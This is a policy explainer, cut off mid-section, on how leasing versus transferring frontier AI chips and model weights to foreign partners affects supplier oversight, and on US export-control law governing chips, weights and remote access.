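# Leasing or Transferring Frontier AI to Foreign Partners: What Chip and Model-Access Controls Can Oversee

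## What changes hands when AI is leased, and when it is transferred?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day, and few companies have the money, chips and staff to build one. Governments, firms and public bodies in other countries want to use them. A developer, or the government whose laws bind it, can give a foreign partner access in two broad ways. It can transfer the technology by giving the partner possession of the chips or the model itself, so that the partner can run the AI alone. Or it can lease the technology, in which case the supplier keeps it and the partner uses it over a network.

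People use "leasing AI" for arrangements that leave the supplier with very different amounts of knowledge and control, depending on who holds the chips, the model's weights, the records of use, the encryption keys, and some way of turning the service off. The usual argument for leasing, that a supplier who keeps the machinery can watch what the partner does with it and can stop, is therefore only sometimes true.

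### Chips, weights, training and running

A current AI model is a network of simple calculating units, and the strength of each connection between them is a number called a weight. Developers train the network on enormous amounts of text, images or audio, and an algorithm sets the weights by adjusting them whenever the model makes mistakes. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts, the first stage of training takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

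What comes out is a file. It is a large one, but anyone who has it can copy it like any other file.

Running the finished model, called inference, also takes chips, though far fewer for a single copy. Google Cloud offers a version of its Gemini 2.5 Flash model that customers can run on their own premises using one server with eight Nvidia H200 chips. Flash is one of Google's lighter models, and a busy ministry might need several such servers. But training takes tens of thousands of chips, so many states that could never train a frontier model could easily house the machines to run one.

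A partner needs both weights and chips to run a model on its own. A partner with only chips can download weights that a developer has published, or train its own model if it has enough chips and engineers. A partner with only weights can rent chips.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes a model, such as GPT-5, from a system, such as ChatGPT, which combines a model with other software that may include a filter to block harmful requests and answers. Whoever runs the system decides whether the filter stays on and who keeps the logs.

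### Six arrangements

The arrangements below are ordered roughly by how much the partner holds, from nothing to everything. Those in the middle can't be strictly ranked, because a partner may hold model weights but only rent chips, or own chips but hold no weights.

Hosted access from the developer's country is at one end of the range. The partner's software sends a request over the internet, and the developer's machines run the model and return the answer. The weights of such models typically stay on US servers. Reddie (2026) writes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that "what crosses borders is access to capability rather than possession of technology". Foreign public bodies already work this way. The European Parliament used Claude, the model of the US developer Anthropic, to make 2.1 million archive documents more accessible. It did so through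 Bedrock, an Amazon cloud service, according to Anthropic's *Deploy Claude confidently, wherever you are*.

A leased model may run outside the developer's country. According to Anthropic's *Data residency*, the company's own service stores customers' data only in the United States but may, by default, run the model in any region where the company has capacity. Customers pay 10 percent more to keep the computation in the US.

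Even here, the model's answers leave for good. A customer can use them to train another model, a technique called distillation, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions researchers who made highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples. The answers can also be sensitive themselves. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* describes a test of models from four leading US developers. Every model produced information in at least one category that US arms-export rules would probably cover, though the testers didn't build anything from the answers to check their accuracy.

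A developer can also serve the partner from a data centre inside the partner's country while running the service itself. OpenAI lets approved customers choose among ten regions for storing their content, but it offers to run the model inside the region in only three of them: the United States, Europe and the United Arab Emirates. A ministry in London or Tokyo that picks its home region gets local storage and, quite possibly, a model running somewhere else. Where the model does run locally, the weights sit on foreign soil. Winter-Levy (2024), in *The AI Export Dilemma*, sets out the worry of those who favour tight control, which is that physical access would help a host state steal the weights, and that it could even seize the building. (How well a supplier can protect weights abroad is a large question of its own.)

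A partner that rents compute gets bare computing power and decides what to run on it, though from outside the arrangement can look much like other AI leases, with foreign users, a data centre and a monthly bill. These deals can be large. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, cites a $1.2 billion deal that gave the Chinese company Tencent access to 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips through a Japanese cloud provider. Tan also cites INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that used around 2,300 leading-edge chips in an Indonesian data centre to train systems for financial and scientific work.

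Then there is the sealed model, which puts a working copy of the weights in the partner's own building and tries to keep the partner from reading them. It relies on confidential computing, meaning hardware that keeps data encrypted even while the chips work on it. NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* describes the sequence:

1. The developer ships the weights in encrypted form, with the software that will run them.
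2. The partner's machine starts that software inside a protected area of memory.
3. The machine proves cryptographically that it has approved hardware and unaltered software, a check called remote attestation.
4. Only then does a key service release the key that unlocks the weights, and it releases it into the protected area alone.

The machine's operator can switch it on or off but cannot read the weights or the requests passing through it. Google Cloud's *Overview of Gemini on GDC connected API* describes a product in which the customer is responsible for the hardware and Google for the software. The customer buys the server, a Google technician installs the software on site, and all the customer's data stay on the premises. The server must stay constantly connected to Google, and if the connection drops for more than 30 consecutive minutes, the model shuts down until the connection is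 restored.

A supplier can instead sell the partner chips outright. The buyer then picks the model, keeps the logs and controls the power supply. A government can attach conditions to the sale through an export licence, which permits a supplier to send a controlled item to a given user. However, the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) judges the US conditions on H200 chips difficult to audit and enforce once the chips are in China. The Chip Security Act, a US bill aimed at the diversion of sold chips to unauthorised users, was still before Congress in April 2026, according to Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026).

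In a full transfer, the developer gives the weights privately to one partner or publishes them for everyone. Anyone who holds the weights can run the model without restrictions, retrain it for other purposes, or study it to build a competitor.

| Arrangement | Chips | Weights | Usage records | Encryption keys | Off switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access from the developer's country | Developer or its cloud provider | Developer or its cloud provider | Developer, by default | Developer; under some contracts the customer, for stored content | Developer |
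| Hosted access from a provider-run data centre in the partner's country | Provider, on the partner's soil | Provider, on the partner's soil | Developer, often without the text of requests | As above | Developer; the host state could also close or seize the site |
| Rented compute | Cloud provider | Tenant, for whatever model it chooses | Cloud provider has volumes and bills; tenant has the content | Tenant, if it encrypts its work | Cloud provider, for the chips only |
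| Sealed model on the partner's premises | Partner | Encrypted copy in the partner's building | Partner | Developer's key service | Developer, while the connection is required; partner, by cutting the power |
| Chips sold to the partner | Partner | Partner, for whatever model it can get | Partner | Partner | Partner |
| Weights handed over or published | Partner, or a cloud it rents from | Partner, or anyone | Partner | Partner, if it uses any | Partner; for published weights, nobody |

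### Four powers, and a ministry that changes its mind

Oversight consists of four powers: identifying the user, including whoever is behind the account; seeing what the user does with the AI; refusing one use while allowing others; and ending access altogether. A supplier can have any of these powers without the rest.

Suppose a foreign ministry starts using a model to translate treaty drafts and embassy mail. A year later, it begins giving the model intercepted messages between exiles, first to translate them, then to list who is in touch with whom and who plans to attend a protest. Assume the supplier objects to this use and any contract it has with the ministry forbids it.

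With hosted access from the developer's country, the developer has all four powers on paper. It knows who holds the account, or the reseller does if the ministry bought access through one. It can keep logs; OpenAI's, for instance, may include requests and answers and are kept for up to 30 days by default. The developer can also block a kind of request or close the account. But it may not recognize abuse early, because translating an intercepted letter is the same task as translating the embassy's own letter. Abuse may look normal for the first month, until later requests or a pattern over many weeks reveal it. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges more generally that some serious risks may show only across several interactions.

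If the developer serves the ministry from a data centre in the ministry's own country, it can still refuse or end service. It tends to see less of the ministry's use, though, more because of contract terms than location. OpenAI requires customers who choose any region outside the United States to get approval for special monitoring terms, and the two standard options keep nearly all customer content out of its abuse logs. (Customers in the US region can apply for the same terms.) Automated checks still run on each request. Under a newer design that OpenAI previewed in August 2026, automated systems also examine related requests together, and the company receives the category and severity of an alert but never the text unless the customer shares it. The developer might therefore have to decide whether to cut off a foreign government without reading the messages behind the alert, which is harder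 than deciding with access to them.

If the ministry instead rents chips and runs a model of its own choosing, the cloud provider can see how much computing it uses, because providers bill by the chip-hour, as *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) points out. Traffic patterns could also help the provider tell training from inference. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) proposes that providers also keep records, verify what customers run, and cut off violators, but it aims these duties at very large workloads, costing tens of millions of dollars or more. The ministry's workloads are small, and its translation and surveillance are both inference, so metering can't tell them apart. According to Tan, cloud providers generally say they do not monitor customers' workloads, though they have the technical means.

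The compute provider therefore has almost no power to refuse a particular use, since it would first have to inspect the workload. It can still end the lease if, say, a newspaper exposes the surveillance, but the ministry can then take its model weights to another provider. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) raises this problem for identity checks in general, since a customer whom one provider turns away can split its work across several providers or countries.

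The sealed model gives the developer the oddest combination of powers, because it has a strong power to end use but almost no way of finding out when it should. Google knows which machine runs the model, since the buyer has to supply the hardware's identification tags and let a technician in, but it doesn't necessarily know who is using it. The customer keeps the records of use; SiliconANGLE (2025) listed audit logs and access controls among the features that customers of Google's on-premises platform receive. The developer keeps a blunter power to refuse. NVIDIA's *Appendix C. Component Responsibilities and Interfaces* specifies that, in the company's reference design, the developer controls the software image in which the model runs, so the ministry cannot simply strip out whatever refusals and filters the developer has built in. The model also stops without the connection, so the developer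 could shut the ministry down within the hour.

Even a shutdown triggered by losing contact with Google requires a connection in the first place. In Google's announcement of Gemini for customers' own premises, Shirodkar (2025) described both connected and air-gapped versions of the underlying platform. An air-gapped machine has no link to the outside, so this kind of shutdown cannot work on it.

Once the ministry owns its chips, the seller knows who bought them but little about what has happened since the sale. It can't see or block the ministry's translation or surveillance, or switch anything off, unless someone has built such controls into the chips or the licence and can enforce them. Otherwise, it can only withhold the next shipment. If the ministry also receives the model's weights, it can choose whether to keep or remove the model's refusals. After a private transfer, the developer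 at least knows who has the weights and can go to court or withhold the next version. If the developer published the weights, it may never learn that the ministry is using them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that nobody can recall published weights, and that users can strip their safeguards more easily and run them where no one is monitoring. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the spread of risk after such a release as irreversible, and therefore also calls for tools to trace harmful models already in circulation.

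### Whose oversight, and over what

The developer, the cloud company and their home government, treated so far as one supplier, may each hold different powers over the same user and want different things. Under hosted access, the developer sees the requests and runs the filters. The government mostly acts through the developer, and Reddie describes firms becoming "de facto gatekeepers" as a result, with commercial incentives that needn't match public aims. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter placing export controls on two of its models, and Anthropic restricted access for all users, inside and outside the United States. A partner can therefore lose access to a hosted model through a decision by either the developer or the developer's government, even if it has not misused the model.

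A government may also see what the company does not. Tan notes that US surveillance law lets the authorities collect intelligence from American cloud providers on foreigners abroad, which is one reason some analysts would rather keep Chinese firms on American clouds than push them off. The value of this access depends on the contract, because a later order cannot recover a request from the provider's files if the provider kept no record of it.

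When chips are sold, by contrast, the government has more leverage than the model developer. The developer of the model the buyer runs may have no relationship with the buyer, while the government that licensed the sale can still use its license conditions, penalties and say over future exports.

The rest of the argument depends most on the distinction between leasing a model and leasing chips, which policy debates often blur. *America Should Rent, Not Sell, AI Chips to China* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, argues for renting as a way to keep America's edge in chips. A provider that rents out chips can later withdraw the computing power, which a seller cannot do. But the customer chooses which model to run on them, so its requests don't pass through a developer's filter, and a developer's terms of use apply only if the model comes with them.

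The two leases also end differently. A ministry that loses access to a hosted model keeps the answers it has already received, while a tenant that loses its chips may keep a whole model, because the weights it trained on them are a file it can copy elsewhere. Tan writes that Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips that they used remotely in Southeast Asia. Cancelling those contracts would slow their next model, but the companies would keep their existing ones.

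## Which laws reach chips, weights and remote access?

Congress and the US Commerce Department built American export law around items that move, such as a chip shipped abroad or model weights copied to a foreign server. When a foreign customer rents a chip or sends requests to a model, the chip and the weights stay where they are, so for years this kind of access usually required no license. Commerce narrowed this gap for large chip rentals in November 2026, though some lawyers doubt that it had the power to do so.

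### How export licensing works

The underlying statute is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which Congress passed as part of a defence authorisation law, according to Bloomberg Government's *H.R. 2683, Remote Access Export Controls* (2026). The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies it through the Export Administration Regulations, which cover commodities, software and technology. "Technology" here means the information needed to develop, make or use a controlled item.

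An exporter has to work out what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. The Commerce Control List gives each controlled item a code (advanced AI chips come under 3A090, and computers containing them under 4A090), and the code and destination usually determine whether the exporter needs a licence. But the user and the use can also trigger a licence requirement, even for items that aren't on the list. BIS keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations that face special restrictions, and its end-use rules cover activities including work on missiles and on chemical or biological weapons. Many of these rules apply only if the exporter has "knowledge", which the regulations define to include awareness of a high probability, so an exporter can't safely ignore strong hints.

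BIS then decides on each application under a stated policy, which may be a presumption of approval, a presumption of denial or case-by-case review. It can attach conditions to a licence, such as limits on who may use the item. It can also write to one company and tell it that it now needs a licence for particular exports. Lawyers call this an is-informed letter, and it lets BIS act fast, without publishing a rule for everyone. (Commerce's June 2026 letter to Anthropic also singled out one company, and its legality is in dispute.)

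Technology can count as exported without leaving the country. If a company in California shows controlled technology or source code to a foreign engineer in its own office, the law treats this as an export to the engineer's country, called a "deemed export". Much depends on the recipient. In Just Security's examples, the same information might need no licence for a Canadian in Canada, trigger the deemed-export rules for a South African in the United States, and be off limits entirely for a Russian in Russia.

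### Why renting a chip was not an export

In October 2008, well before anyone had a frontier model to lease, a company asked BIS whether selling computing power over the internet made it an exporter. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) replied in an advisory opinion the following January. Applied to chips, its reasoning goes like this:

1. The regulations apply when someone sends a commodity, software or technology abroad, or releases it to a foreign person.
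2. A company that ships a server full of chips to Jakarta sends a commodity, so it is exporting.
3. If the company keeps the server in Virginia and a customer in Jakarta uses it online, the company provides a service. In the opinion's words, it "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user".
4. The customer's results do cross the border. But the regulations define an exporter as a person in the United States with authority to control the sending on behalf of whoever benefits most. The customer benefits most and is not in the United States, so the customer can't be the exporter. The provider isn't the exporter either, unless it acts as the customer's agent.
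5. Because the service falls outside the regulations, the provider has no duty to ask about the customer's nationality.

The fifth step removed a legal reason for providers to find out who their users are, which is the most basic form of oversight.

There were exceptions. A provider that also sent the customer controlled software or unpublished technical manuals was exporting those items. Americans who knew that their service would directly help with chemical or biological weapons anywhere, or with missiles in certain countries, needed a licence even if the service was outside the regulations. Treasury sanctions could apply separately. If a provider had received its computers under a licence that barred certain nationals from using them, the bar stayed in force, though BIS waived it for clouds that spread work over so many machines that nobody could tell which one a customer was using.

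The opinion considered only modest uses of the service. The company described customers who stored data or ran "pre-determined programs", and said the provider could not see which application a customer was running. A tenant who trains a large model and downloads the weights gets much more from the service, but under the reasoning in the fourth step, those weights are treated like any other results.

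BIS extended this reasoning twice, including in an opinion on cloud computing and deemed exports, dated January 11, 2011 in its list of *Advisory Opinions*. Nixon Peabody (2011) explained that employing foreign computer staff did not make cloud companies "deemed exporters". The law firm also complained that BIS had covered only a few scenarios and had put the burden of compliance on the user instead of the provider.

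The third opinion comes closest to leasing a model. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) considers customers who used software on a US server without downloading it, including encryption products that some foreign governments would have needed a licence to receive. BIS found no export of software, because the foreign user sends data in and gets processed data back. It therefore saw no basis for requiring a licence, even when the user was a government. A ministry that sends documents to a model in Virginia and gets translations back fits this description well. BIS did add that there "may be export of technology in this context". This qualification matters more now that the software can write engineering instructions.

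DeButts (2014) considered the guidance complete after the third opinion. Providers could lawfully serve customers abroad without export authorisation, as long as they did not themselves export controlled software or technology.

### Chip controls from 2022, and a short-lived control on weights

BIS turned to AI chips on October 7, 2022, with a rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) describes as covering advanced computing chips and the computers that contain them. The main target was China. This left open the possibility that a Chinese company would buy through a subsidiary somewhere else, so from November 17, 2023 BIS also required a licence for chips going to companies with headquarters in Macau or in any country under a US arms embargo, wherever the company's subsidiary happened to be. China is on the embargo list. (The regulations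 call the embargoed group D:5, and lawyers tend to do the same.)

The 2023 rule covered chips "for" such a company. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), the rule did not expressly state whether chips that a Malaysian data centre buys and rents to a Chinese company are for the owner or the tenant, and data centres sprang up across Southeast Asia to serve Chinese tenants.

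In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a much broader rule, which became known as the AI Diffusion Rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) revised the chip controls and added a control on model weights. King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* (2025) explains how the rule would have worked.

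For chips, the rule required a licence worldwide, with exceptions. Eighteen allies and partners, including Britain, Japan and Germany, got the easiest terms. Most other countries each got an allowance of 790 million units of total processing performance (TPP) for 2025 to 2027, equal to roughly 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. TPP is a chip's peak speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. A country could double its allowance by giving the US government assurances.

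BIS created a new technology code, 4E091, for the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Sending such weights abroad would have required a licence, with a presumption of denial for recipients from outside the 18 favoured countries. Recipients from those countries could have used an exception if they stored the weights in a facility that met set security standards. The rule also covered weights produced abroad on chips subject to US controls.

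Published weights were exempt, and so were unpublished models less powerful than the best published one. A US developer would therefore have needed a licence to give a controlled model privately to an Indian bank, but not to publish it for the whole world. Exempting published weights made some sense, because a licence can't do much about a file that anyone can download, and in January 2025 nobody knew of a published model above the threshold. The exemption for less powerful unpublished models would have loosened the control as published models improved.

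4E091 controlled the transfer of model weights, so it did not cover ordinary hosted access, in which a foreign customer sends requests to a model but never receives its weights. It did affect rented compute. Companies that BIS had approved to build data centres abroad needed further authorisation to rent out capacity for training a 4E091 model to a company from outside the favoured countries. BIS also warned cloud companies inside the United States that if they trained a controlled model for a local subsidiary of such a foreign company and handed over the weights, they should suspect that the weights were about to be sent abroad. In 2009 BIS had treated whatever a customer computed as the customer's affair, but by 2025 it had put one kind of result, the weights of certain models, on the control list.

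The rule never operated. Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply with most of it, but that month the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. The formal rescission came 18 months later.

In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) relaxed one control on China itself. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review of licences for some chips to China and Macau. The chips must have a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, and the applicant must meet further conditions. BIS named Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples.

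The Diffusion Rule's unclear status also left exporters unsure which older rules still applied. On May 31, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) issued guidance stating that the licence requirement for companies from embargoed countries predated the Diffusion Rule and remained in force. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) interprets the guidance as resolving the ambiguity. It did so for chip purchases by Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, but according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), Chinese companies could still rent computing capacity outside China that autumn.

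### The November 2026 rule on remote access

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on November 19, 2026. As an interim final rule, it binds companies while the bureau collects comments.

BIS attaches the licence requirement to the chip, and makes it depend on what the data centre will do with the chip, rather than simply declaring that renting is an export. As National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains, a company needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the data centre gives, or will give, a company from Macau or an embargoed country access to more than 12 million TPP. Access through an intermediary counts, as does the combined capacity of linked data centres.

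Twelve million TPP is about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to a TechCrunch calculation cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Tencent's 15,000 chips through a Japanese provider would far exceed that threshold, and so would INF Tech's roughly 2,300 in Indonesia, by a smaller margin. The threshold mostly applies regardless of what the chips are used for, although BIS exempted the commercial recommender systems that shops and social networks use. A company that spread its rentals among unconnected data centres, with fewer than 750 chips in each, might stay below the threshold.

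The requirement can also apply to chips that are already installed. Under the regulations, a change of use or user within one foreign country is a "transfer (in-country)", which can need a licence just as an export can. So if a data centre in Johor bought its chips to serve local banks and later leases most of them to a Chinese developer, it may need a US licence. Data centres that already served such customers above the threshold got 90 days to obtain a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). According to the same paper, the rule also requires a licence when someone uses remote access to train or supply models for these companies. A Chinese developer therefore can't avoid the rule by having a foreign firm train a model and send it the weights.

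The rule largely reverses the 2009 position on knowing your customer, at least for exporters and foreign data centres in this trade. BIS expects exporters to keep records of how the data centre checks its customers, including whether anyone from an embargoed country directly or indirectly owns or controls them. If the data centre doesn't provide enough information, the exporter must treat that as a red flag and resolve it before shipping. These checks cover who the customer is and how much computing it gets, so a customer from an unlisted country can do almost anything with the chips without triggering the rule.

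BIS also added licence requirements for shipments to places where it sees a higher risk of diversion: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for US-owned companies that meet reporting requirements. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with a narrower exception for preapproved entities. The same rule tightened US control on rented chips and removed 4E091, the dedicated control on unpublished weights. A developer that wants to send weights to a foreign partner still has to watch for embargoes, prohibited users and prohibited uses, and could receive an is-informed letter, but no list entry specifically covers frontier weights.

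It is uncertain whether BIS could lawfully do all this. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) argues that BIS appears to be claiming power over a service that foreign companies provide, not just over chip exports, and that BIS had earlier lobbied for a new statute on the apparent premise that it lacked this power. BIS says the rule protects "existing restrictions" from circumvention. That argument looks fairly strong for a chip that leaves the United States after November 2026, because conditions on the end use of an export are ordinary export law. It looks weaker for a chip that a foreign company has owned for years, when the only change is that a different customer has logged in.

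It is also disputed whether the 2023 rule already covered rented compute. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* reports that BIS now reads the rule that way, which would mean that years of openly conducted business violated it. But the opening summary of the November rule describes "new restrictions", and the 90-day period for existing providers also fits a new duty better than an old one.

### What the Remote Access Security Act would change

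The *Remote Access Security Act*, a bill in the U.S. Congress that BIS had lobbied for, would settle much of the argument by adding remote access to the activities that Commerce may control, alongside exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country. The bill defines remote access as a foreign person's use of an item over a network, from a different location than the item's, if the Secretary of Commerce determines that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

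This definition is broader than the November rule in two ways. First, it applies wherever the item is, so it would cover a Chinese company renting chips in Virginia. The November rule seems to miss that case, because nobody has exported the chips and BIS's summary refers to overseas data centres. Second, the definition uses the word "item", which in export law includes software and technology as well as chips. Commerce could therefore plausibly use the Act to require licences for hosted access to a model, including access by a foreign ministry, once the Secretary had made the risk finding.

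Before anyone needed a licence under the Act, Commerce would have to write regulations and keep the relevant committees of Congress informed, though it would not need their approval. The definition covers even negligent access, which could expose careless providers to civil penalties, but the bill leaves the standard of intent for criminal cases unchanged.

The House passed the bill 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026, and the Senate referred it to its Banking Committee, according to The Lobby's bill-tracking page *Remote Access Security Act*. A Senate version from David McCormick, a Pennsylvania Republican, had gone to the same committee the month before. In mid-November the Senate still had not passed the bill, but Nvidia was already warning its customers about the legal risk, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule*. By early December it was one of several chip bills before Congress,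 some of which lawmakers hoped to attach to the annual defence bill, The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* reported. If the bill doesn't become law before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

The Cloud Security Act, a more modest proposal that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced in June 2026, would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). Providers would have little to report unless they monitored their customers' work.

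### Can a model's answer be an export?

The 2009 and 2014 opinions concern the service and the software, so an individual answer from a model could still be controlled technology, as Just Security argues at length. The regulations define technology by its content, so it doesn't matter whether an engineer or a model wrote the instructions for making a controlled radar component. The State Department's separate rules for military items define "technical data" in much the same way.

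Both sets of rules exempt public information, and models learn largely from public text, but Just Security gives several reasons why the exemption won't always apply. A model can combine scattered facts into instructions that nobody has published, or extrapolate beyond those facts. Some of its training material may meet the Commerce Department's test for published information but fail the State Department's stricter one. An answer to one user is also not itself a publication, even if anybody could have asked the same question.

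It's harder to say who the exporter is. Just Security argues that it is the company that built the model and gave the user access, because that company chooses the filters and decides who gets an account. But BIS used the same definition of "exporter" in 2009 to find that cloud providers weren't the exporters. I think the law would have to distinguish the two cases by how much the provider contributes. In 2009 the customer supplied the program and the data, and the provider couldn't see either, whereas an AI developer supplies the model that composes the answer. BIS hasn't ruled on the point.

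If Just Security is right, developers have a serious compliance problem. Civil liability for export violations is strict, so a developer could be liable even when a user tricked the model into answering. Classifying one piece of technical information can take an expert hours, and the result depends on the recipient's nationality and location, which users can fake. Refusing everything that might be controlled would make the model useless for much of aerospace, advanced manufacturing and ordinary engineering research. The developer's own foreign employees may also use unreleased models that lack the public version's filters, and a controlled answer to an employee could be a deemed export. Developers could address this internal risk with the kind of written plans that universities and defence contractors already use, which combine staff screening, access limits and logs.

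Controlling a model's outputs would give its developer a legal reason to refuse some requests from abroad, but only requests for technical information on the control lists. It would not stop a ministry from using the model to identify exiles who plan to attend a protest, because a list of names is not instructions for making a controlled item.

### The countries where the chips sit

The November rule depends on data centres in countries that have their own laws. Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls, but it acts against businesses that use its territory to evade them, according to HeadTopics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said on November 17 that the government knows how data centres in Singapore deploy their advanced chips and can help US officials carry out checks there. However, most chips recorded as sales to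 Singapore never enter the country. According to 2025 figures, Singapore accounted for 22 percent of Nvidia's reported revenue, but only about 1 percent of the chips were in use there.

Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told data centre operators to comply with the American rule. Malaysia will also require data centres to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, The Vanguard USA reported. Officials could use those figures to estimate how much computing a site can do, but not to identify which company is renting it.

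## Does renting chips give more control than selling them?

In August 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia would pay the US government 15 percent of its revenue from selling China the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. That week the research institute RAND published a commentary arguing for renting the chips to China instead.

The commentary makes four claims about control. A provider can shut off a tenant at any stage, whereas a sold chip disappears into a data centre with unknown users. A provider can check its customers for links to the Chinese military. Customers find it much harder to pass rented access to someone unauthorised than to pass on a chip. And leases expire, so each renewal is an occasion to bargain, while buyers replace their chips only every three or four years. (There is a commercial claim too. US cloud companies buy the chips and then collect rent on them,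 so American industry gets paid twice.)

Just Security's *Selling AI Chips Won't Keep China Hooked on U.S. Technology* compares selling chips to selling generators, and renting them out to supplying electricity. A generator maker has no say over what its customers power with it, whereas an electricity company keeps control of the supply and the price. The analogy fits a renter with only one possible supplier, but it fits less well when the renter can choose among many cloud companies in several countries, because much of an electricity company's control comes from being the only local supplier.

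Those who favor selling chips to China worry most about how it will respond if it can't buy them. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) argues that depriving China of US-designed chips pushes it to develop its own faster. Renting partly addresses this concern, since a tenant in Shanghai would still be building on American hardware.

The proposal to rent chips rather than sell them is older than the H20 deal. Foreign Policy's *The Cloud Can Solve America's AI Problems* (2023) called the year-old chip controls too blunt, because they hit harmless commercial buyers, and too leaky, partly because people who couldn't buy chips could legally rent them. It proposed the cloud as the solution, although cloud rental was already one of the leaks. How much control renting gives depends a lot on who owns the chips and what that owner checks. The record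 on both looks rather different from the RAND proposal, which was written with companies like Amazon and Microsoft in mind.

### The rentals on record

Some early rentals were from American providers, with the chips located in the United States. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, rented Nvidia's best chips from Oracle this way, according to TweakTown's *Loophole*, which repeats what anonymous sources told The Information. China Telecom reportedly made similar arrangements with other providers.

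The larger recorded deals are in Asia. Jacobs, in *Alibaba and ByteDance are moving AI training offshore*, cites a Financial Times report that Chinese developers shifted steadily to foreign data centres after April 2025, when Washington tightened controls on the H20. Alibaba and ByteDance leased capacity in Singapore and Malaysia from non-Chinese operators and did part of the training for their Qwen and Doubao models there. DeepSeek was the exception among the big Chinese developers because it had stockpiled enough Nvidia chips before the bans to keep training in China.

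Tan considers INF Tech's roughly 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia enough to fine-tune an existing frontier model, but orders of magnitude too few to train a new one. Tencent's December 2025 deal is much larger, covering 15,000 B200 chips, and works out to $80,000 a chip.

Two other deals are much larger. The House Select Committee on the CCP, which focuses on competition with China's ruling party, cites reports that ByteDance was deploying about 36,000 B200 chips in Malaysia through a company called Aolani Cloud, in a build-out worth more than $2.5 billion. Aolani reportedly owned about $100 million of hardware before the deal, so a single tenant accounted for a roughly 25-fold expansion. Tencent has a deal with Oracle for 100,000 chips in Southeast Asian data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*.

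According to the committee, Chinese companies train their most advanced models on American chips abroad and use domestic chips mostly for running models at home. This split isn't strict, since Moonshot, a Chinese start-up, discussed renting clusters of 8,000 or more Blackwell chips in Europe to serve its models to users.

### Was it legal?

Nearly everyone in the business thought the rentals were legal. In May 2026, Tan called them "perfectly legal", including those inside the United States. A Singapore data-centre executive told the Financial Times that they were "an obvious choice" for Chinese customers who wanted the best hardware and wanted to stay within the rules.

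There was already one exception for the most worrying uses. In May 2025 BIS warned that supplying chips to a foreign cloud provider could require a licence if the provider used them to train models for Chinese companies and the models would serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. Mondaq's *BIS Lays Groundwork For More 'High Probability'‑Based Enforcement* (2025) explains that the requirement depended on "knowledge", which the regulations define broadly. BIS added that it might put a foreign company on the Entity List for such work even if the company had broken no rule. Providers therefore took a risk if they never asked what their tenants were training, but the risk apparently deterred few of them.

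Under BIS's disputed reading of the 2023 rule, the need for a licence depends on the tenant's share of a data centre's computing power. According to WilmerHale, BIS holds that exporters already needed a licence if a Chinese company was the "exclusive or primary" remote user of a data centre, with more than 50 percent of its computing power, and it told companies in violation to disclose their violations. On this reading, exporters could have needed a licence if a Chinese company rented 2,300 chips in a small data centre, but not if it rented 15,000 in a huge one. Reuters' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026) reports that Tencent has said its leasing complied with export controls.

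Under the November rule, a Chinese tenant's total matters more than its share. Providers that were already over the threshold have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence.

### What a provider can learn without reading the data

Suppose a cloud company leases 15,000 chips to one tenant and promises not to look at its data. It still learns a good deal.

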